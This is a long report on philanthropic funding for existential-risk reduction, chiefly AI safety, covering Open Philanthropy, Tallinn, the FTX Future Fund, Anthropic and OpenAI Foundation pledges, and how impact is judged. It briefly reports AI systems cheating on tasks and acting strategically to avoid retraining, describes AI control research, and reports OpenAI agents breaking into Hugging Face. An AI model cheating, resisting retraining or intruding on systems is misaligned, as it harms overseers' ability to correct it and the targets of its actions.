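The best objection to diversification is that, by the funder's own figures, spreading its grants gives up three quarters of the expected good. Small donors had heard that they should give everything to one charity, and it is not obvious why moral uncertainty should change that advice.

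Karnofsky gave several reasons to fund more than one cause. Returns fall as a cause receives more money, and a foundation with billions of dollars can give a small field all it can use well. In the example, returns to existential risk would have to fall by 95 percent before bed nets became the better choice. That might happen if a field with a few million dollars a year suddenly received hundreds of millions. Working on several causes also gives a funder experience it can use if it later changes its mind. And people with different worldviews might all agree to share the money if they had to decide before knowing which of them would control it.

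The figures are also hard to compare, because the 1,000 units and the 10 come from different moral theories with no agreed exchange rate between them. The theory that uses the largest numbers will determine the result almost regardless of how likely it is to be true. Even if the funder cut the 20 percent chance to 1 percent, existential risk would still score higher, by 11 units to 10. Karnofsky had long distrusted such arguments, so he had reason to want a rule that limited their influence.

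A funder that divides its money among causes still has to compare them to decide whether existential risk gets a tenth of the budget or half. If it recognises two separate worldviews concerned with the long-term future instead of one, it may give that future twice as much. Open Philanthropy, in *Technical and philosophical questions might affect our grantmaking*, admitted that its way of comparing causes was "very intuitive and heuristic". Diversification therefore seems most useful as protection against a badly mistaken estimate, and much less useful for deciding how much each cause should get.

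### How much it gave

In 2014, Berger knew of no catastrophic risk, apart from nuclear security and climate change, that received $10 million a year from philanthropists. GiveWell planned to make serious commitments to a few causes that year, probably at $5 million to $30 million a year each. A single commitment of that size could have doubled the private money in a field. The team missed its deadline by about a month and then loosened the plan. It kept a longer list of causes and aimed to make at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning either a grant of $5 million or more or a full-time hire.

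Total giving grew quickly after that, as these figures show.

| Period | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | At least $1 million | Donors' initial commitment to GiveWell Labs |
| December 2011 | $750,000 | Good Ventures' grants to GiveWell's two top charities |
| 2012 to early 2019 | More than $500 million | Over 500 grants, all causes |
| 2012 to about 2020 | More than $1.1 billion | About 1,000 grants, all causes |
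| 2025 | $40 million | One call for proposals in technical AI safety |

The two large totals come from the Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda* (2019) and a later edition, *GPI research agenda version 2.1*. Both include funding for poverty, farm animals, scientific research and American policy, so they are only an upper limit on what catastrophic risks received. They differ by about $600 million, which is more than the project had given in total by early 2019.

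In January 2018 Karnofsky expected the largest share of the available money, probably at least half, to go to causes chosen for the sake of the long-term future. This was a plan for money the couple would spend over decades, so it doesn't give the share in any particular year. Annual figures for catastrophic risks are also hard to compare because many grants run for several years. Counting the Berkeley grant when Open Philanthropy awarded it adds $5.5 million to 2016, while spreading it over its term adds $1.1 million a year.

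### The AI programme in 2025

Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, explained why the funder still put so much into AI. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems more capable and weaker ones to prevent disasters whose harm would fall on everyone. Berger and Oehlsen worried most about people using AI to design biological weapons or entrench dictatorships, humans losing control of AI systems, and changes fast enough to cause a war. They said these concerns no longer rested only on theory, since existing systems had cheated on tasks and acted strategically to avoid retraining.

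Their grants fell into three groups. The first paid for visibility, such as tests of what new AI models can do and public data on how fast the technology is advancing. The second paid for safeguards, including research on controlling AI systems, better security and proposals for regulation. The third paid for capacity, mainly by training people and helping them change careers. In its early years, Open Philanthropy deliberately funded people who disagreed with each other because it didn't know which policies would help, and it still did so in 2025. It had funded the groups behind two papers whose results suggested opposite answers to whether AI helps people make dangerous pathogens, though they studied somewhat different conditions.

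Relying on one foundation had drawbacks. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that Good Ventures supplied much of the philanthropic money for AI safety and declined some promising opportunities, such as certain conservative AI policy groups that were a poor fit for it. Coefficient Giving's staff had also been slow to act on their view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and were "playing catch-up". The staff, who were looking for donors, estimated that they could usually point them to projects two to five times as cost-effective as what Good Ventures' next dollar would fund.

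A new donor could also bring in more of Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Many organisations wanted less than half their funding to come from Good Ventures, to avoid depending on it. If an organisation keeps to that limit, each dollar from someone else lets it accept almost another dollar from the foundation. GiveWell had told donors in 2011 to ignore matching offers because the large donor would usually have given anyway, but here the foundation's extra money depends on the other donor's gift. By October 2025 the funder was advising more than twenty other individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and inviting anyone with at least $250,000 a year to join them.

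## Other large donors and the size of the field today

Jaan Tallinn was funding work on existential risk before effective altruism had a name, and by 2024 he was giving about $51 million a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's richest recruit, funded the field for less than a year, with a fortune built on fraud. People and foundations that own shares in AI companies now have far more to give than either man. The OpenAI Foundation ended 2025 with assets of about $167 billion, and Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to donate shares worth over $100 billion. Little of this money has reached charities so far, and most of what has been announced is for causes other than existential risk.

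### Donors who came without the movement

In 2001 the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent the use of nuclear and biological weapons. Turner promised it $250 million, which he expected to pay largely out of his shares in AOL Time Warner. The share price collapsed soon afterwards, and the pledge shrank as a result.

Peter Thiel, one of the Singularity Institute's main donors around 2010, began giving before GiveWell had any full-time staff. MIRI later listed his foundation's donations as totaling about $1.6 million. He stopped supporting the cause, and in lectures in 2025 he treated people who want to stop AI as a danger themselves.

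Tallinn, who had made his money from Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and arranged to meet him. He later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and then the Future of Life Institute. By his own accounts, his grants rose from about $4 million in 2020 to $22 million in 2021, $23 million in 2022, $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024. He had promised that each year from 2021 he would give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. The lowest price in 2024 was about $2,100, which made his minimum for that year about $42 million.

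Much of this money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making recommendations in 2019. Several advisers each judge how much good each additional amount of money would do at every applicant, and software turns their judgements into a proposed set of grants. Suppose an adviser with $300,000 to allocate values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points and the second at 4, and the same amounts for group B at 7 and 6. The software selects the grants worth 10, 7 and 6, so B gets twice as much as A, although A had the best single use for money. Tallinn then decides how far to follow each adviser. Dividing the money makes sense for him because he gives enough to use up an organisation's best opportunities.

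Elon Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the summer before he committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. By July the institute had chosen 37 research teams to share about $7 million. Musk also gave roughly $40 million to OpenAI while it was still purely a nonprofit.

Vitalik Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and had previously given to MIRI, donated to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. He sent it Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him the coins unasked. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million, several times what Tallinn gave in the five years to 2024.

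Tallinn and Musk came to existential risk directly through Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing, without first funding bed nets. Members of the movement had expected a slower route: people would join to help the poor and later turn to existential risk. The direct route worked at least as well with very rich people, but it depended on writers who were themselves living on donations to the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute.

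### Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

In 2012 William MacAskill had lunch with Sam Bankman-Fried, a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was thinking of working for an animal charity. MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning money and giving it away. Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm, donated about half his salary and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By early 2022, published estimates put his fortune above $20 billion.

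That February he and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, who had made the case for reducing existential risk at the 2012 online meetup, ran it, with MacAskill as an adviser. They planned to give at least $100 million in the first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September the total was about $160 million, seven times what Tallinn gave that year.

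FTX failed in November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that the money was missing. The fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The $160 million is therefore the amount promised. Some grantees never received their money, and others returned theirs because bankruptcy lawyers could reclaim recent payments. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, returned $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

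Earning to give had never produced anything on this scale. Giving What We Can's donors probably give about $8 million a year to existential risk reduction, so they would need twenty years to give $160 million. But the money belonged to FTX's customers, and Bankman-Fried's supporters had not allowed for that possibility when they estimated what a recruit was worth. Organisations had hired people and started projects relying on his promises. Anyone who counts the grants as a success when calculating a multiplier should also count the refunds, the abandoned projects and the donors whom the scandal put off, though nobody has a good figure for the last of these.

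### Advisers to other rich donors

Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise part of the proceeds from selling their companies, usually years before any sale. In 2011, Muehlhauser had likewise advised donors to pledge income they had not yet earned. Once the money arrives, the staff recommend charities in several causes, and donors can also give through pooled funds, including one for global catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes a grant from that fund to improve how the US government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI. The staff chose this grant because many donors were already trying to prevent companies from releasing unsafe systems, while fewer were preparing for what happens after a release.

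Longview Philanthropy, a British organisation founded in 2018, concentrates more on catastrophic risks. It gives individual advice to people who donate millions and helps them find grants to make in AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy.

In 2012 the hope was that evaluators would steer rich people towards funding existential risk reduction, and these organisations now do that work. Their influence is hard to measure because donors who ask Longview for advice are usually interested in the subject already. The advice may improve their choice of grants without increasing the amount they give. Founders Pledge has more chance of changing where the money goes because it meets people earlier, when they may have no cause in mind. However, many of its members choose climate change or global health.

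### Anthropic's founders and staff

Long before they helped found Anthropic, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei discussed which charities do the most good. They were doctoral students sharing a car to an event for holders of an academic fellowship, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Dario Amodei later worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's 2011 post on doubtful estimates. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz was another early investor. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

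FTX also bought a stake for $500 million. The managers of its bankruptcy sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to help repay creditors.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its charitable pledges consist almost entirely of shares. Canelakes (2026) sets out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* who controls those shares and when they might be turned into cash.

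| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | $95 | Most shares are locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion | $95 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' promise of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | Lockup of up to a year, then undecided |

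Anthropic created the Public Benefit Fund in October with 5 percent of its shares. Its board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 sale price, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the first increase would come at $124.50. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has not yet explained how it will choose recipients.

The employees' programme is closer to paying out. About half the staff take part. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. If the estimates of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching shares are right, the match averages 2.3 to 1, and longer-serving staff pledged about two thirds of the employees' shares. GiveWell's advice to ignore matching offers does not apply here, because Anthropic would otherwise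 have kept the matching shares.

The founders' promise is the largest and the least secure. Anthropic's stock-market filing described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the seven founders have not settled on amounts, dates or recipients. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported in October that the founders' stock was worth about $99 billion at the last private share price, which made the promise worth $79 billion. A month later the promise was worth $112 billion, although the founders had not pledged any more. The combined value of the other three sources fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within the first three days of trading. Turner's pledge to the Nuclear Threat Initiative shows how much such a promise can shrink before a charity receives the money.

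Nobody has said how much of this will go to existential risk. If employees gave a tenth of their pledges and the match to the field over ten years, it would receive about $700 million a year at $87.64 a share. A tenth is about the same proportion as Giving What We Can's donors give. A tenth of the founders' promise, on the same terms, would add $1.2 billion a year. AI company staff may well care more about AI risk than ordinary pledgers do, but many may also think their employer already deals with it.

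The gifts and grants announced by late November are mostly for causes other than existential risk. Canelakes lists $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It is the only one of the four aimed at the dangers of AI systems themselves, and it counts as political spending, not charity.

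### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran a business inside it. In October 2025 it finished turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26 percent of its shares and a right to more. The foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, its shares were worth $140.2 billion and its right to more was worth $26.8 billion, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It then had more assets than the Gates Foundation or Harvard University.

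Some of the funding for this came from donors worried about existential risk, including Musk and Open Philanthropy. Neither has any say in how the foundation uses its shares.

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million, or 0.02 percent of what it owned at the end of the year. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in grants to 208 local American charities that December, nearly all of the year's total. In March 2026 Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, including the first part of an earlier, open-ended commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for protecting society from the risks of AI.

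The grants it announced over the next six months were spread widely.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | Research on how AI will change work and prosperity |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people |
| Life sciences | $100 million | Using AI against Alzheimer's and other diseases |
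| Community organisations | $59.5 million | Local services, arts, journalism and health |

The jobs figure comes from an interview, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, with Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme. Zaremba gave the resilience figure in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and it covered grants that his team was still finalising in June. The last row includes the $50 million that 163 groups received in October, described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Resilience makes up about a quarter of the total, and only part of that money concerns extinction or near-extinction.

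By early December the foundation had approved about $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. It therefore seems to be keeping its promise for the first year. (OpenAI the company announced a separate $1 billion in September. As described in The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), that money takes the form of cheap access to its own security tools, with training and support, for water utilities, local governments and similar bodies.)

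Zaremba wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. He still considered this central but now "only one part of the puzzle". His programme is therefore broader than anything the Singularity Institute would have funded. Someone who cares only about extinction would see the work on engineered pandemics and on keeping control of AI systems as relevant, but not the research on how chatbots affect children.

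People from the movement have some influence over the OpenAI Foundation. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life-science work, came from Coefficient Giving, where he had overseen more than $500 million in grants. Paul Christiano, who had taken part in the 2012 debate about how to fund the field, joined the foundation's board in September.

### How fast to spend it

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The estimate spread widely among charities, and a debate about timing followed.

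Some effective altruists thought $1 billion a year was too little for a foundation the size of OpenAI's. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, which here would be over $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not legally a private foundation. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to fulfil its $25 billion commitment, and people who expect dangerous AI within ten years would regard most of that money as too late. The foundation also holds nearly all its wealth in one company, so it could lose the money in a fall in AI shares before spending it.

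Waiting has advantages if the shares keep rising. Let *g* be the yearly growth of the assets and *d* the fraction by which a dollar's usefulness falls each year. A year's delay does more good if

(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

If the shares grow by 20 percent a year, waiting is better as long as usefulness falls by less than about 17 percent a year. For safety research, that rate, *d*, could easily be higher. A method that researchers develop in 2027 can shape many later AI systems, while the same method developed in 2035 may come too late to affect the decisions that matter.

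A donor might also want to hold AI shares because the shares gain most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work would most need money. But the donor has to sell them while there is still time to hire people, and a fast advance leaves little time. This is therefore a stronger reason to keep some of the shares than to give slowly now.

Many charities worry more about using the money well than about how soon it arrives. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier generations of the rich, but knew of few technology executives who had succeeded in giving away most of their money. Donor-advised funds, which Karnofsky recommended in 2012, make it easy to delay giving,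 because donors get the tax benefit at once and can leave the money in the fund for years.

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, prepared for a boom in donations by securing a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, had been building relationships with the advisers who help new donors plan their giving. He thought effective altruists had learned not to depend on a single funder.

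Much of this preparation is for causes other than existential risk. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Peter Singer called the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty, and animal charities were also hopeful. People who made their money from AI may pay for a lot of global health work, such as bed nets, which would be the reverse of the switch the movement hoped for in 2012.

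### How much the field receives

Informal tallies put philanthropic spending on AI safety at around $100 million a year in 2023 and 2024, with Open Philanthropy the largest source. The tallies vary because some include only technical research, while others add policy work, training or field-building, and because some count a multi-year grant entirely in the year it was awarded. The table adds up some more recent figures, most of them from the funders.

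| Funder | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | First half of 2026 | $130 million | AI resilience, including grants not yet final |
| Tallinn | 2024 | $51 million | All his grants |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $40 million | One call for proposals in technical AI safety |
| Giving What We Can's donors | 2025 | $8 million | A tenth of recorded gifts, the share found for 2020 to 2022 |
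| AI Safety Fund | To December 2025 | $5 million | Eleven projects |

The last row comes from *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Tallinn was among the fund's early backers, so a little money may be counted twice.

These sums add up to $234 million. They come from different years, and the OpenAI row includes work that many people would leave out. But the table omits most of Coefficient Giving's grants for AI and biosecurity and everything from the Future of Life Institute, Longview and Founders Pledge, so the true yearly total could easily be twice as high. Around 2013, all the groups that worked on global catastrophic risk as a whole had a few million dollars a year in total. If that was $5 million, funding has grown nearly fiftyfold by this incomplete count.

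The field remains a tiny part of philanthropy. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, about 2,600 times the total in the table. Even if the field's total were $1 billion, it would be less than 0.2 percent of American giving.

Government funding for AI safety has become comparable to private funding. In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and funds research. That was about as much as philanthropists worldwide were spending on AI safety in a year. Private donors had no part in the decision, though many researchers they had funded were available to advise on the taskforce or work for it.

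Company spending is much harder to compare. Zaremba wrote that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but gave no figure. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes the system easier to sell, so an accountant could put the same researcher's salary under safety or under product development. The $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, which some of the world's richest companies set up together, is easier to classify because it went to outside researchers. It is about a fiftieth of the incomplete total above.

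### How much of the money the movement caused

An estimate depends mostly on which donors count. The strictest estimate includes only money that people recruited by the movement would not have given otherwise. Giving What We Can's evaluators credited the organisation with about a third of its members' relevant giving, and a third of $8 million is about $2.7 million. The loosest estimate includes all the money given by donors who rely on advisers from the movement.

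| Whose money counts | Amount | Share of the $234 million | Share without the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited members, only the extra giving | $2.7 million | 1% | 3% |
| Recruited members, everything they give | $8 million | 3% | 8% |
| Adding Moskovitz and Tuna | $48 million | 21% | 46% |
| Adding Tallinn | $99 million | 42% | 95% |

The 42 percent figure is too high. Tallinn was already supporting the Singularity Institute in 2010, when Giving What We Can was a year old and funded only poverty relief, so the movement doesn't deserve credit for his decision to give. Its members have often advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though, so they have probably influenced which organisations he supports.

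The 1 percent figure is too strict because it leaves out Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money would probably not have gone to AI and pandemics without GiveWell's research. A fair estimate would count most of their existential-risk giving as redirected money and use a larger number than the table's $40 million. If Coefficient Giving's existential-risk grants actually came to $200 million, the total would be $394 million, and the third row would rise to 53 percent.

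The strict version would have given a very different answer in 2022, because Bankman-Fried was a recruit by any definition and his fund promised more that year than Tallinn gave from 2020 to 2024. An estimate published in September 2022 would have attributed a large part of the field's income to recruitment, but most of that income was gone two months later.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants have lowered the movement's share since then. The foundation's wealth comes from the commercial success of AI, and it would have had a great deal to give away even if nobody had founded GiveWell. But OpenAI grew out of the same worries about advanced AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had spread, and it accepted money from the movement's main funder. If the movement claimed credit for the foundation's grants, it would also have to accept some responsibility for the race to build the systems that the grants are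 meant to make safer.

### What is left for pandemics and nuclear weapons

Biosecurity still attracts new donors. Berger ranked it first among catastrophic risks in 2014, and it is one of the OpenAI Foundation's four resilience areas. Zaremba wants to prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks. These would also help against natural diseases, so a donor can justify them without counting future generations. AI has also made the case for biosecurity easier to explain, because people can now imagine a chatbot helping someone design a virus. The FTX Future Fund was another large source of money for this work until it collapsed.

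Work on nuclear weapons policy has lost funding. The MacArthur Foundation, for many years one of its largest private funders, decided in 2021 to wind down its nuclear programme. Longview and Founders Pledge tried to fill part of the gap, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative continues its work. Most estimates of total private giving for nuclear security have ranged from $30 million to $50 million a year. Governments spend far more, but they rarely pay outsiders to question their weapons policies.

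Neither the OpenAI Foundation's programmes nor Anthropic's announced commitments cover nuclear war. Support for nuclear security in surveys of effective altruists has also fallen since 2020. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco through the end of 2027, about as much as private donors worldwide give in a year to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

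## What the money bought and whether it lowered the risk

Donors concerned about existential risk have paid for research groups, training programmes, policy institutes and work on engineered diseases. Many of these projects have produced results that outsiders can check, but nobody has shown that the projects lowered the probability of extinction. Some critics think one of the largest early grants, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, increased that probability.

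### What donors paid for

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's donors and organisations, reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made about $330 million in grants to reduce AI risk by 2023. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that they were on track to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026 alone, several times the incomplete total given above for the whole field.

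The table lists some of the projects. Most of the entries come from Coefficient Giving's 2025 list of its own successes. The nuclear research entry comes from Founders Pledge, and the Resolution entry comes from the 2026 update.

| Project | What donors paid for | What has come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench | Tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Evaluators run both tests before companies release new models |
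| Epoch AI | Public data on AI progress | The British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited it |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Policy research at Georgetown University | Data on AI investment and computer chips for officials and journalists |
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses on AI safety | More than 4,500 people trained |
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | Research on how to end a nuclear war after it starts | Too recent to judge |
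| Resolution | $160 million for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving | Too recent to judge |

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has one of the longer track records. It began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave the students $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

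Some of those alumni would have found such jobs anyway, since a programme this selective admits able people who are already keen. If 60 in every 100 would have done so, MATS added 20 researchers to the field per 100 alumni rather than 80. MATS could investigate this by tracking the later careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would make a fair comparison. At its admission rates, it rejects more than 1,300 applicants for every cohort of 100.

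Redwood Research works on AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries to get around its safeguards. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started, and Britain's AI Security Institute now does similar research. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the attack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right, as few others were paying for it. But Redwood arrived after the attack and could only help explain it.

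Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has worked on the danger from mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, published a warning in *Science* against creating them, though nobody was close to doing so. Donors who helped persuade scientists to stop this early may have removed a grave danger for little money, but it's also possible that nobody would ever have made the bacteria anyway.

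### Reviews of past grants

Berger admitted in his 2026 letter that he had struggled for years to describe the organisation's record crisply. When the organisation changed its name in November 2025, his staff drew up a short list of successes. They credited their health grants with saving over 100,000 lives and their farm-animal work with improving the lives of more than three billion animals. For AI, they said they had "jumpstarted the field". Unlike the health and animal claims, which count those who benefited, the AI claim is about how much research now exists.

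In a 2020 survey, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy also asked people what had influenced them, with questions about their life stories and about particular organisations. The survey had only about a tenth as many respondents as that year's Effective Altruism Survey, but they answered in much more depth. This is a sensible way to find out which programmes bring people into a field, but it relies on memory and is less likely to reach people whom a programme put off.

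Open Philanthropy's movement-building team later reported spending less time judging whether projects deserved money and more time creating new ones, partly because it had come to know its grantees well. This saves effort, but a grantmaker who helped create a project may be slower to notice that it is failing.

An outside review covered much smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and gives them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up 23 of the fund's grants at least two years after it awarded them.

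| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere found that about 40 percent of the money went to projects that did at least as well as expected. The figure would be 76 percent if every project he found little information about had also succeeded. He relied mostly on brief internet searches, and when he followed up on some of the obscure projects, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

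One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at around 7 cents a view. Sempere noted that the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, and nobody knew whether they had. Another grant, of $50,000, kept a community centre in Moscow open, but Sempere relied largely on the organiser's account for that result.

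Sempere found the overall success rate disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. People who had already done similar work seemed to do better. He was surprised that neither the fund nor its large donors had done such a review. He kept most of his individual assessments private because public criticism could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. As a result, outsiders can't check most of them.

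### Why a fall in risk is hard to detect

Researchers cannot test AI safety funding the way a health charity can test bed nets, by comparing villages that received them with villages that did not. They have no comparable world in which nobody funded AI safety, and the outcome they want to prevent can happen only once. Campos and Schiff point out that even if no catastrophe occurs, it will be hard to say which projects helped, or whether any did.

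Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century and that a donor wants to know whether the field has cut it to 10 percent. Humanity would survive a given decade with a probability of about 97.8 percent if the work had failed and 99 percent if it had succeeded. A donor who started with even odds and then saw ten safe years should put the chance that the work succeeded at 50.3 percent. Survival is very weak evidence, and it would take centuries of it to settle the question. (Thorstad's doubts about how much a fall in risk is worth would remain even then.)

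Funders therefore rely on intermediate results, such as papers, staff and laws. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental campaigns, which can track carbon emissions or water quality. They also explain why a researcher's output overstates what a grant achieved. If ten other teams were pursuing the same question, one of them would probably have found the answer soon anyway. The researcher might also have done something more useful without the grant, or the money could have gone to someone else.

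Staff numbers are also misleading because someone trained in AI safety can join an AI company and help it build more powerful systems. People in the field call this kind of side effect a "capabilities externality". Lightcone Infrastructure, which supports the community around AI safety, closed one of its main programmes partly because its leaders weren't sure whether the programme had done more good than harm.

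Laws are just as difficult to judge, because no one can count a law's passage as a success without knowing whether it raises or lowers the risk. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Muehlhauser asked whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks, or increase them by favoring countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure whether faster AI development would help or hurt.

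### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this relationship rather than from the work it funded.

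It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. OpenAI did become one of the leading AI companies, but that doesn't show that a donor could influence it.

The size of the grant drew immediate criticism. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI was gaining more respectability than money, since a funder known for worrying about AI had publicly backed it. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

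Critics now argue that the grant helped OpenAI grow and so left less time to prepare for dangerous AI. Moskovitz defended the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round earlier or received more from other donors. He hoped the grant had slowed AI development slightly.

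One of Moskovitz's critics compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough. Thirty draws would give a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of a breakthrough. If the laboratory could already afford 300 draws, another thirty would raise its chance only from 95.1 to 96.4 percent. Moskovitz rejected the analogy. He had served on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors pay for an exciting story and modest progress without waiting for a breakthrough.

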